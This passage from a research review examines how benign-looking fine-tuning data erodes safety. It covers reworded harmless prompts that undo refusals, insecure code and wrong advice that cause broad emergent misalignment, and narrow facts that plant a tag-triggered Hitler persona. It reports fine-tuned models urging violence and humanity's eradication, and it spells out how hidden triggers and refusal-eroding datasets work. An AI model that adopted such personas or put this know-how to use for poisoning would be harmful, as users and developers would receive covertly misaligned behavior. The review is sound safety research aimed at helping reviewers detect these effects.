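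Each cell comes from a single training run, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between 5% and 69% is probably too large to be chance. A more serious weakness is that Wang and colleagues inferred the shortcut from the results and did not observe it. A direct test would be to give the model trained with words at the end harmless prompts with the same words scattered, and see whether it refuses again. They also have no way to tell in advance whether a dataset offers a shortcut. They tried measuring how easily a simple classifier separates the altered prompts from the originals, but every keyword version got the maximum score. Without a better measure, anyone can explain away a dataset that does no damage by saying that it must contain a shortcut.

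The result also depends on when training stops. In a similar experiment on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, words at the end raised harmful compliance early in training, but most of the increase disappeared as training continued. With scattered words, harmful compliance fell only partway back.

### A dataset without conspicuous words

SafeOff, the main dataset in the paper, consists of harmless instructions reworded so that the model is more inclined to refuse them, each with its original answer. One asks why people saw Abraham Lincoln's election as unprecedented, and another asks for a review of a recent space disaster film. Some of the wording is clumsy, but it is less obvious than odd words in the middle of otherwise normal instructions, which a reviewer would probably notice. Llama Guard flagged none of the examples as harmful. Llama-3.1-8B refused 34.2% of the prompts before training and 1.9%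 afterwards.

Wang and colleagues then had a judge model score each trained model's responses to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). These are the averages on the same set of requests as in the keyword experiment:

| Training data | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original harmless instructions | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Reworded harmless instructions (SafeOff) | 2.56 | 2.82 | 2.08 |
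| Openly harmful data | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.59 |

SafeOff also did more damage than the original instructions, but less than the harmful data, on two other sets of harmful requests. By phrase matching, the SafeOff version of Llama-3.1-8B complied with 94% of requests, almost as many as a model trained on harmful data. The judge's average score of 2.82 suggests that many of its answers neither refused nor gave much harmful help. Even the top score of 5 can overstate the harm. When asked for a fake news story to cause panic, the smaller Llama model wrote a news item that exaggerated the pace of global warming, and the judge gave it a 5.

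Llama-3.1-8B refused ordinary instructions about as often after training as before. On 200 that it had not trained on, it refused 3.5% after training and 3.0% before. Rewording the instructions did much less damage than SafeOff. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 16% of harmful requests after training on plain paraphrases of the instructions, compared with 4% after training on the originals and 94% after training on SafeOff.

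In the experiment most useful to a reviewer, Wang and colleagues varied the size of the transition and kept the answers the same. They took 100 instructions, chose four rewordings of each that the model was progressively more inclined to refuse, and trained Llama-3.1-8B separately on each set of 100.

| Prompts refused before training | Refusal loss per token | Harm score after training |
|---|---|---|
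| 6% | 1.19 | 1.07 |
| 18% | 0.89 | 1.62 |
| 49% | 0.58 | 1.72 |
| 88% | 0.26 | 2.03 |

A reviewer who read only the answers would find the four sets identical. Each set again had one run, but the order matches the theory's prediction at every step.

It is unclear how many such examples a dataset can safely contain, because their share alone doesn't determine how often the model complies with harmful requests. In a fixed set of 1,000 examples, with original instructions making up the rest, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 15% of harmful requests when half the examples came from SafeOff, 30% when 70% did and 94% when all did. But when Wang and colleagues kept all 1,000 SafeOff examples and added 2,000 dialogue summaries, the model complied with 96%, although SafeOff was only a third of the mix. With 2,000 maths problems instead of the summaries, it complied with 56%. Either the absolute number of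 SafeOff examples or the kind of data around them must also matter, but these experiments can't separate the two.

### Is it the same change as harmful training?

The models' behavior supports the claim that harmful and harmless data can produce the same change, but the evidence from their weights is weaker. Wang and colleagues compared the weight changes from SafeOff with those from two harmful datasets and from ordinary training on the original instructions. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Across all the weights examined, SafeOff's changes had a similarity of 0.62 with ordinary training and 0.14 with one of the harmful sets. Ordinary training scored 0.11 with that same harmful set, so SafeOff was barely closer to it. When they kept only the 5% of weights where SafeOff and ordinary training differed most, SafeOff's similarity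 with the harmful set was 0.13 and ordinary training's was 0.04. SafeOff and the harmful data may have some effect on the weights in common, but it is a small part of what training changed.

Wang and colleagues also tried to show that the damage depends on the direction of the change. If it does, training on the same reworded prompts with refusals as the answers should be harmless. Harmful compliance did fall to 0%, but one of the two models trained this way refused every ordinary instruction, and the other refused 66.5% of them. Wang and colleagues rightly consider the question unresolved, because a model that refuses nearly everything will also refuse harmful requests.

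Other research makes a shared mechanism plausible. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) describes three models fine-tuned on 300 harmful examples. A simple classifier applied to their activations could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, even though the models now mostly complied with the harmful ones. The fine-tuning had evidently left the models' recognition of harm in place but weakened its link to refusal, as an "offset" would.

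Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that refusals of harmful and harmless prompts tend to rise and fall together. They identified eleven directions in the models' activations, each linked to a different kind of refusal, such as refusing for safety or for lack of information. Pushing the activations along any of these directions increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. Removing the safety direction eliminated almost all false refusals, but also most safety refusals.

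*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found that the gradient for refusing a harmful request resembles the gradient for refusing a harmless question that looks harmful. The paper uses this to explain why safety training causes false refusals. To first order, a training step on one example changes the loss on another in proportion to the dot product of their gradients, which is the same in either order. So if learning to refuse the harmful request makes the model refuse the harmless question, training it not to refuse the harmless question should make it less likely to refuse the harmful request.

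### How much of the earlier damage this explains

Safety offset learning can't fully explain why models refuse less after ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues also tested the 100 Alpaca examples that He and colleagues had picked for their similarity to harmful data. Llama-3.1-8B refused only 2% of these prompts before training, so training had almost no refusals to reverse. Its harm score still ended at 1.59, higher than the 1.07 it reached after training on the reworded set, of which it had refused 6%. School maths problems are an even clearer case, since an aligned model has no reason to refuse them. The loss of refusals after training on them must have another cause, such as the change in opening words.

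Another possibility is that some "benign" datasets were not entirely benign. When Wang and colleagues ran earlier datasets through Llama Guard, it flagged 0.6% of the cleaned Alpaca data and 5.0% of a set from Qi and colleagues' 2023 paper, in which a system prompt casts the model as an absolutely obedient agent. A few harmful examples may therefore have contributed to damage that researchers attributed to harmless data. They probably don't account for much of it. Llama Guard flagged none of He and colleagues' 100 examples, and those did more damage to Llama-3.1-8B than the obedient-agent set, which left it at 1.00. (Llama Guard also makes mistakes, as it did with the single-letter answers to safety questions.)

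### Training a model to stop refusing innocent questions

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is a problem for users, and developers have good reason to reduce it. Al Hasan and Biswas tested models on harmless questions that look risky and found that Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of them, while Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.70%. Suppose a developer collects innocent questions that a model has refused, has someone write good answers, and fine-tunes the model on the result. Every example requires the model to go from refusing to answering. The questions come from real users and vary in wording, so they may offer no shortcut. The project could therefore meet both of Wang and colleagues' conditions without anyone intending harm, and a content filter would pass every example.

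Preference training carries the same risk. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, Yoon, Jeung and colleagues found that training a model on harmless preference pairs that favor helpful answers over refusals can make it refuse less often in general, including when requests are harmful.

However, several projects have reduced over-refusal without losing much safety. In *Just Enough Shifts*, Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat in the ordinary way on a mix of harmless prompts, harmless prompts that look harmful, and harmful prompts. The model then answered 81.3% of innocent questions that look harmful, up from 61.5%, while its refusals of harmful requests fell only from 99.6% to 99.0%. Their training data included harmful requests, an important difference from the imagined project above.

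To test how much the harmful prompts matter, Chen and colleagues trained the same Llama model on 200 harmful prompts with refusals, 200 ordinary prompts and 100 innocent questions that look harmful. The share of questions it answered on the hardest test of over-refusal rose from 26.5% to 66.0%, and its safety score on one set of harmful requests stayed at 96%. When they halved the weight of the harmful examples in training, the safety score fell to 86%, and the model answered only 2.5 percentage points more of the innocent questions. The refusals were evidently preventing a loss of safety that the other examples would have caused.

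Matched pairs, in which a harmful and a harmless prompt share a subject, are a more precise version of the same remedy. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained a model to refuse manipulative political requests and still answer factual ones. Adding matched pairs cut refusals of harmless prompts in a separate test from 32.9% to 4.2%. Refusals of harmful prompts fell less, from 91.9% to 87.7%, but the model still complied with about 50% more harmful prompts than before.

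The same researchers also observed the reverse effect. Training only on refusals of political requests cut unsafe answers on three broad tests from 26.26% to 0.14% and raised refusals of safe prompts on another test from 2% to 74%. This makes it less surprising that a model can also learn to comply with requests far outside the subject of its training data.

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), the loss of safety was also modest. Adding an equal number of harmless prompts that resemble attacks to a training set of difficult harmful prompts raised an 8-billion-parameter model's harmful compliance rate from 2.1% to 5.1%. Its refusal rate on such harmless prompts fell from 74–84% to 30–51%, depending on the test set and on which harmful prompts were in the training data.

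In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained base models on answers that discuss both the safe and the unsafe reading of a question, and found fewer false refusals with no loss of safety. Base models have not yet learned to refuse, so the training had no established refusals to undo. The results show how to build a better-calibrated model from the start, but offer little evidence about correcting one that a developer has already aligned.

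A model can have low rates of both over-refusal and harmful compliance. Across their 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found practically no correlation between the two (−0.032), and Qwen-2.5-7B had less than 1% of both. But this comparison is between finished models with different training, so it doesn't show what happens when a particular model learns to answer questions that it used to refuse.

### What a reviewer has to run

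A reviewer can't tell from a sensible question and answer in the training data whether the current model would have answered similarly or refused. To find out, someone has to run that model on the prompts and compare its responses with the targets. This takes little compute compared with fine-tuning, and also computing the refusal loss would catch prompts that the model answers but comes close to refusing.

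The result holds only for the model the reviewer used in the check. Before any training by Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B answered 84.4% of the over-refusal questions, while Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 26.5% of them. The Llama model would have to change much more to give the same set of helpful answers, so a developer who switches models would have to repeat the check.

A high refusal rate is a reason for caution, but it predicts the damage poorly. In the keyword experiment, two datasets with a 100% refusal rate led to harmful compliance of only 13% and 17%. A low rate doesn't mean a dataset is safe either, as He and colleagues' 100 examples show. In a project meant to reduce over-refusal, the rate will be high by design, so it is more useful to check whether the dataset also contains enough harmful requests paired with refusals. A reviewer can at least tell by reading whether it contains any.

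## Insecure code and the spread from a narrow task to broad misalignment

Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, maths problems or reworded harmless questions can make a model refuse less. Fine-tuning on insecure code barely affects refusals but can cause emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues first reported and named in 2025. *Nature* published their work in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

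The code in this training data contains security flaws, and an expert who read it carefully would reject it. It looks harmless only to a casual reader or to a filter that searches for violence and abuse. An expert would expect a model trained on it to write unsafe code, but would have had little reason to expect the model to recommend violence as well.

### The original experiment

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), who repeated the experiment at OpenAI, describe the dataset in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* as 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with vulnerable code. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) print an example in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. The user supplies an unfinished program that fetches a web address, and the assistant adds a check that the address belongs to mycompany.com. But in the pattern it uses, the dot before "mycompany"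 stands for any character, so an attacker could register hooks-mycompany.com and pass the check. To someone skimming the answer, the check would look like a careful security measure.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then asked it questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers told users to electrocute themselves or called for the eradication of humanity. A version trained on secure code did not behave this way.

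The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. It was about 20% on the eight best-known questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions afterwards because the answers were interesting.

Schreiber and Goldstein also repeated the experiment on GPT-4o. On the eight questions, 7.5% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code and 0.2% after training on secure code. Differences in scoring could explain part of the gap between 7.5% and the original 20%, since Gupta and colleagues moved the rate more than threefold just by rescoring the same answers. The contrast with secure code is large in either case, and it also appears on other tests:

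| GPT-4o | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a deception test | 51.4% | 50.0% | 26.9% |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 75.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% |
| Alignment score on 240 unfinished sentences | 91.8% | 90.4% | 77.0% |
| Refusals of harmful requests | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |

The damage varied across the eight questions. The insecure-code model scored 32 points lower on alignment than the secure-code model when asked for its wish, but less than 3 points lower when a user said they were bored.

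### The same code, requested for teaching

Betley and colleagues also trained a model on data in which the user asks for insecure code for an educational purpose, such as a class on security. The answers contained essentially the same vulnerable code, but this model did not become broadly misaligned.

The control rules out any explanation based on the answers alone, such as that vulnerable code damages a model whatever the prompt asked for. Fine-tuning conditions each answer on its prompt, so the same answer after a different request is a different training example. A reviewer who inspects only the answers, for example with a vulnerability scanner, would judge both datasets the same.

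Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain the difference by asking what sort of character would give this answer to this request. In their view, a language model learns from its original training text to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They state the idea in words, but it can also be written in terms of probability. For a character $c$, a request $x$ and an answer $y$,

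$$p(c\mid x,y)\;\propto\;p(c)\,p(y\mid x,c)$$

A competent, honest programmer rarely answers an ordinary request with vulnerable code, while a malicious or careless one does so more often. A training example with such an answer is therefore evidence that the Assistant is malicious or careless, and training on it makes the Assistant more so. If the user asks for vulnerable code to teach with, an honest programmer would write it too, so the example is only weak evidence of character. Marks and colleagues compare this difference to the one between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

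A simpler explanation also fits. An aligned model probably already writes flawed code when asked for a class, so the teaching examples require little change in its behavior, while the ordinary requests require it to switch from safe to unsafe code. Fine-tuning a model that refuses to write vulnerable code even for teaching could distinguish the two explanations, because the teaching examples would require a large change in its behavior but still imply nothing bad about the Assistant's character.

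A model that shows no broad misalignment on standard questions may still show it on other prompts. Developers have turned the control into a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which they rewrite training prompts to ask openly for the unwanted behavior. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a test in which this cut misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%, but prompts aimed at the behavior could still bring much of it back. Similarly, the models of Dubiński and colleagues passed the standard questions but failed when a prompt resembled the training data.

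### Bad advice, and rewards for bad answers

At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues tested whether the effect was specific to code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each question, it wrote one correct answer, one obviously wrong answer and one subtly wrong answer. The obviously wrong answers were often absurd, such as advice never to see a doctor. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of the fields made it broadly misaligned, but correct answers did not have this effect. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

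Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones. The scoring may explain part of the difference, because the judge counted absurd replies as incoherent and the models trained on obvious errors gave more of them. Still, the subtle errors, which reviewers are most likely to miss, were at least as harmful as the obvious ones.

The loss of safety training can't fully explain why fine-tuning on bad data makes a model broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training and answered nearly every request. Before fine-tuning, it scored 7% on their misalignment test, mostly because of a few narrow faults such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users. After fine-tuning on wrong answers, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version, even though it had few refusals to lose.

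They also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. In the earlier experiments, another model had been instructed to write the bad answers, which might have passed on more of that model's behavior than the errors. Here the model wrote its own answers and received only a numerical score for each. It still became misaligned, which suggests that training can easily produce the broad change. The models sometimes referred to another identity in their written reasoning, such as a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT".

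The amount of bad data needed to cause misalignment depends on the subject. In datasets of 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for code, 75% of the examples had to be insecure, with secure code making up the rest.

### Persona features

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that expresses a model's activations as a combination of a few features, in this case drawn from 2.1 million. Each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the features often match recognizable concepts.

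They first measured how active each feature was on the test questions before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 that had risen most. They then tested whether these features affected behavior by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction $d$ to the activations $h$ as the model answers:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

Steering the original GPT-4o towards some of these features made it misaligned, and steering the misaligned models away from the same features improved their behavior. Wang and colleagues kept the ten features with the strongest effects.

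The strongest feature, named the "toxic persona" feature, responds most to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text and to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) that ask the model to play a role. Several other features respond to sarcasm and satirical bad advice. The proposed explanation is that a model learns such characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens them because they make wrong answers more likely. The model would then also show the characters' other behavior.

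In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found much the same in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning strengthened features linked to jailbreak roles, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened those linked to safety and to being an assistant. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for text connected to the relevant features and found stories about villains and domination. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes similar patterns for character traits, which may also help screen training data.

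Steering is good evidence that these features can cause misalignment. Suppressing them in the fine-tuned models reduced the bad behavior, which is fairly good evidence that they cause it there too. The toxic persona feature also separated all the aligned models in the study from all the misaligned ones, but this evidence is not fully independent, because the researchers had chosen their features partly for being more active in misaligned models. Calling the feature a "persona" is an interpretation, since a feature that responds to villains' speech might represent a character or just a hostile tone.

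Different datasets also produced different kinds of misbehavior. Models trained on insecure code talked more about control and violating privacy, while those trained on bad advice gave users harmful recommendations. A single evil character would not obviously vary this way, though a mixture of characters might.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely the idea explains an assistant's behavior. They note that features inherited from the original training text may be easier for researchers to interpret than features learned later, which would bias the evidence toward the inherited features. The idea is attractive partly because it applies to data with nothing wrong in it, such as old bird names that lead a model to answer as if it were the 19th century.

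### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues argue that explaining emergent misalignment through personas makes an ordinary process seem mysterious. What a model learns from examples affects similar inputs most. If emergent misalignment works this way, the questions most similar to the training prompts should get the most misaligned answers.

They measured resemblance inside the model before any fine-tuning. For each test question they recorded the activations $h$ at the last token, averaged the same activations over the training prompts to get a center $\mu$, and computed

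$$d = 1-\cos(h,\mu)$$

The test set consisted of 822 prompts from real chatbot users that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Six models were fine-tuned on bad advice or insecure code, in twelve combinations of model and dataset, and a judge model scored how evil each answer was. In all twelve combinations, prompts closer to the fine-tuning data got more evil answers. The average rank correlation was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning.

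The pattern is convincing, but the reported correlation overstates its strength. Li and colleagues sorted the questions by distance, averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, and correlated the averages, which removes much of the variation between individual questions. They also reported the correlation at each model's best layer, although many other layers showed the same trend. With insecure code, some of the closest prompts were presumably requests for programs, and a model that answers those with vulnerable code is only doing what it was trained to do.

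In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations on each question before fine-tuning to predict the question's score afterward. They measured how strongly the activations pointed in each of 150 random directions and fitted a simple regression to these measurements. On questions the regression had not seen, it explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores. How the model represents a question before fine-tuning therefore partly predicts what will go wrong on that question afterward.

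A reviewer can't use either method to determine whether a dataset is dangerous. Zhang and colleagues needed scores from the fine-tuned model to fit their regression. The distance doesn't require those scores, but it is calculated only from the prompts. If two datasets contain the same questions, one with correct answers and the other with wrong ones, they have the same center, and any given test question is equally far from both, even though only the wrong answers cause broad misalignment. Distance helps predict where the damage will appear once something about the answers has caused it.

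Li and colleagues also tried to refute the persona explanation directly. They told models to be evil, or showed them eight examples of evil answers, and checked whether closer questions again got worse answers. On average they did not. The correlation was −0.08 with the instruction and +0.43 with the examples, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code. But results with the instruction varied widely between models. One had a correlation of +0.69, while Olmo had −0.66, about the same as its −0.65 after fine-tuning.

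Even a clean result would count only against the idea that fine-tuning switches the model to an evil character everywhere. An instruction is present in every test prompt, but training could strengthen a character mainly in settings like the training data. Under that version of the persona account, the effect should also fade as prompts become less similar to the training data.

Li and colleagues found stronger evidence against simple persona theories. Earlier work had found that models misaligned by different datasets share nearly the same "misalignment direction" in their activations. Li and colleagues found this for medical and financial advice, where the directions had a cosine similarity of 0.77 in Olmo, but the directions for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing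 the insecure-code direction from the same model raised the rate to 15.28%. A single evil persona behind all emergent misalignment would not easily explain why removing the direction found in one model makes another worse. Several overlapping personas would fit better, and Wang and colleagues had also found that insecure code activated the most unusual set of features.

The form of the data matters as well as its content. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as programming exercises, turning a wrong answer about blood donation, for example, into a function with the wrong rule. Across the datasets they tried, changing the format this way cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. They take this as support for their view, because advice resembles the test questions more than code does. It may also fit the persona view, since confidently giving a patient false advice seems a clearer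 sign of bad character than writing a faulty function.

Their account also doesn't explain why scores vary so much with wording. When they added a few random tokens to the end of the eight standard questions, which doesn't change the meaning, the average evil score for a question varied by 52 to 74 points between versions, depending on the model. Distance predicted almost none of this variation. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions did better, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.75, but using it makes the theory much less simple. Most studies ask each of the eight questions in only one wording, so their results may depend heavily on that wording.

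### How often insecure code has this effect

Besides GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained separate versions of each model on secure and insecure code, usually twice with different random seeds, and compared how the versions completed 240 unfinished sentences. Only two of the 12, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned after training on insecure code in both runs. Three others did in one run.

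Both of the consistently affected models have more than 200 billion parameters. Across all 13 models, including GPT-4o, effect size and parameter count had a correlation of 0.67, but the few largest models account for most of that correlation, and GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate. Domingues and colleagues found no clear link with size among their eight models, but the largest of those had only 70 billion parameters, so the two results don't conflict.

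The two studies have similar results for insecure code in smaller models. Across the eight models that Domingues and colleagues tested, fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight standard questions. More detailed tests still showed a 0.18 increase in discrimination, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible change. Fine-tuning on wrong answers to maths problems also produced a rate of 0.00 on the standard questions, but it increased deception by 0.31. The standard questions did not detect either increase, although they rank fine-tuned models reasonably well by overall damage.

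To check that the bad answers were responsible, Domingues and colleagues also trained each model on a benign counterpart of every dataset. For 12 of the 13 datasets, the counterpart had the same prompts with good answers. The average change was 0.233 with the bad answers and −0.023 with the good ones. This is strong evidence that the content of the answers causes the effect, and that fine-tuning on a narrow subject is not enough on its own.

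Insecure code is the only dataset without a properly matched control. Its secure counterpart shares fewer than 5% of its prompts. When Domingues and colleagues trained Ministral-3-14B on the secure code, the model scored 0.275, while no other control scored above 0.090. Some of the damage they measured after training on insecure code may therefore come from training on code in general.

Bad advice misaligns smaller models much more reliably than insecure code does. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became significantly more misaligned on the unfinished sentences. Some of those sentences are about safety and harm, so part of the test is close to the training task. But Wang and colleagues cite work in which models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned but coherent answers to open questions 40% of the time. Insecure code made emergent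 misalignment famous, but it is one of the weaker datasets known to cause it.

### Early stopping and answer length

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment is a product of training for too long. They saved each model every few steps and looked for the last point at which the insecure-code version was not significantly more misaligned than the secure-code one. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the model had learned at least 90% of the task by then. In the other two, it had learned 75% and 87%. They couldn't do this for GPT-4o because OpenAI's service doesn't give customers intermediate versions, so they cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

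These results help a developer who is watching for the problem. Calling the models overtrained is more doubtful, because the full run was a single pass through 5,400 examples, which few developers would consider excessive. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the most affected open model, the safe point came after 8 of 40 steps. A difference can also be real without being statistically significant, and testing many saved versions makes it more likely that one will pass by luck.

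Stopping training at the safe point keeps the model from misbehaving outside the fine-tuning task, but that task was writing insecure code, so the model has learned to put vulnerabilities into its programs. A developer who didn't know the data was flawed would still ship a model that writes unsafe code.

Stopping early also worked badly for medical advice. Misalignment on the unfinished sentences appeared after 39% of the task on average, and Schreiber and Goldstein could not avoid it in any model while keeping 90% of the task performance. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that, with financial advice, a model usually became more misaligned the better it fitted the training data. None of the several learning-rate schedules they tried gave clearly better behavior for the same fit.

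This misalignment can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took GPT-4o that had been fine-tuned on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. About 120 examples reduced misalignment to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, reducing it to 0.5%, although that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that such results can be misleading when the training answers differ in length. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first stage produced misalignment, as expected. In the second, just 40 examples seemed to repair the model, and in the third, the model seemed immune to the risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. With answers of similar length, most of the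 rapid repair disappeared, and the risky advice could misalign the model again.

The experiment shows that a difference no reviewer would consider relevant to safety can determine the result of a safety experiment. It used one model and mainly one subject, however, and doesn't show that OpenAI's secure code had the same flaw. It also doesn't refute the original effect, since Rao and colleagues easily reproduced the initial misalignment. Like GPT-4o, their models treated openly harmful requests much as before.

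### What the challenges leave standing

Two other groups have reproduced the central finding, broad misalignment in GPT-4o after training on insecure code, each using secure code for comparison. Experiments with matched controls extend the finding to training on wrong answers in many other subjects. At least for code, a narrow fault does not spread this way in every model. Whether it spreads also depends on the length of training and the format of the data.

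The two sides disagree about the cause less than their papers' titles suggest, since both hold that the outcome depends on what the model learned before fine-tuning. The persona account better explains why wrong answers lead to malice and why a request for teaching material prevents it, while the distance account better explains which questions are affected. Reviewers can't yet use either account to calculate how misaligned a model will become.

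An expert reviewer would at least have had a warning in this case, because answers that harm the user without any justification in the request are now a known risk well beyond their own subject. It is harder to rely on accurate answers being safe. Zhang and colleagues built two datasets from an online chemistry forum, one of the highest-rated answers and one of the lowest-rated. Training on the lowest-rated answers did more damage, but training on the highest-rated ones also caused broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment in GPT-4o within 5 to 10 steps of training on benign human-written text. The model's answers were also slightly incoherent, so the judge may have marked some confused answers as misaligned.

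## Old bird names and other harmless facts that change how a model behaves

Bird names are a clearer example of harmless data than the chemistry answers, since even a highly rated forum answer can contain bad advice. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on requests to name a bird species. Every answer was one of 208 American bird names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that have since gone out of use, such as "Arctic Yager". The model then took on a 19th-century persona in answers that had nothing to do with birds. Ye and colleagues, who try to cause this persona, among other effects, with unrelated data, describe a model that mentions telegraphs, horse-drawn carriages or Queen Victoria when a user asks about the present.

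This is an example of weird generalization, in which training on narrow data changes a model's behavior in contexts far from that data. The effect varies between models. Betley and colleagues found a much weaker effect in an open-weight model and no significant effect in Qwen3-8B. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 600 examples with the old names, and it showed the persona in only 8.1% of its answers to general questions, on subjects such as immigration and the number of US states.

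A reviewer who reads one of these rows sees a request to name a bird, followed by a bird's name. A keen birdwatcher might notice that the name is outdated and correct it, but would have no reason to expect that training on it would change the model's views on immigration.

### Ninety facts about one man

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions whose answers match Adolf Hitler's biography. For example, the favorite composer is Wagner. No single answer is harmful or identifies him. Every question came with the same unusual instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag. The training data also included 3,000 ordinary instructions and maths problems, which the model had answered itself.

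The trained model still called itself ChatGPT and behaved normally in ordinary conversation, but it acted as Hitler when a prompt included the tag instruction. Dubiński and colleagues found that, when given that instruction, models trained this way named Hitler in 31% of their answers to "What is your name?" and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the standard questions. The 90 facts are about things like music and birthplace, so the model must have drawn the rest of Hitler's character from its earlier training.

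The persona is much more general without the tags and the ordinary examples. Berczi, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on only the 90 facts (*In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*). The model identified as Hitler in 71% of its answers to biographical questions after two passes through the data, and in 99% after five.

They also produced the effect without any training, by putting such facts in the prompt. Llama-3.3-70B identified as Hitler about half the time after six facts. As they added more, its average alignment score on five unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. (On a broader set of 38 questions the fall was smaller, from about 91 to 74.)

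The method can be used for people other than Hitler. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes similar sets of facts for 44 real and fictional figures, including Stalin, Darth Vader and Marie Curie. Each set has 16 facts on topics like birthplace, diet and hobbies, and again only the combination points to the person.

### How weak evidence adds up

The persona account of insecure code treats each training example as evidence about what sort of character would give that answer. The same reasoning extends to a whole dataset. For two candidate characters $c$ and $c'$ and a dataset $D$ of $n$ examples,

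$$\log\frac{p(c\mid D)}{p(c'\mid D)}=\log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(y_i\mid x_i,c)}{p(y_i\mid x_i,c')}$$

if the answers are independent once the character is known. Each row adds one term to the sum.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the odds against Hitler start at a million to one, and each fact is ten times as likely to come from him as from the alternative. After one fact, the odds against him are still 100,000 to one. After six facts they are even, and after nine they are 1,000 to one in his favor. Berczi and colleagues found a curve of this general shape, which stays low for the first few facts, climbs steeply and then levels off. They argue that prompting and fine-tuning shift the same underlying belief about who is speaking, though fine-tuning needn't carry out this exact calculation.

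A reviewer who approves rows one at a time sees only the weak evidence in each row, and can correctly pass 90 rows that together point clearly to one man. A stricter threshold wouldn't help much, because any rule that rejected a fondness for Wagner would also reject a great deal of harmless data about people's tastes.

A reviewer who read all 90 facts together would have a good chance of recognizing him. But the facts make up only about 3% of the full training set, so a random sample of 100 rows would contain about three of them, which is probably too few. Grouping the rows by format first would work better, because all 90 have the same tags.

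This account fits the bird names less well. When Berczi and colleagues put up to 90 examples in the prompt, the bird names produced essentially no change of persona. They suggest that such a change requires a coherent character that the model learned well from its original training text. A list of obsolete bird names could come from someone living in 1840 or, equally, from someone copying out an old book. The broad effect of fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the list is therefore harder to explain.

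### When clean examples bring out the effect

Clarke and colleagues found that examples with little effect on their own can have a large effect once a developer adds clean examples of the same kind. They call this homeopathic learning, after the homeopathic belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

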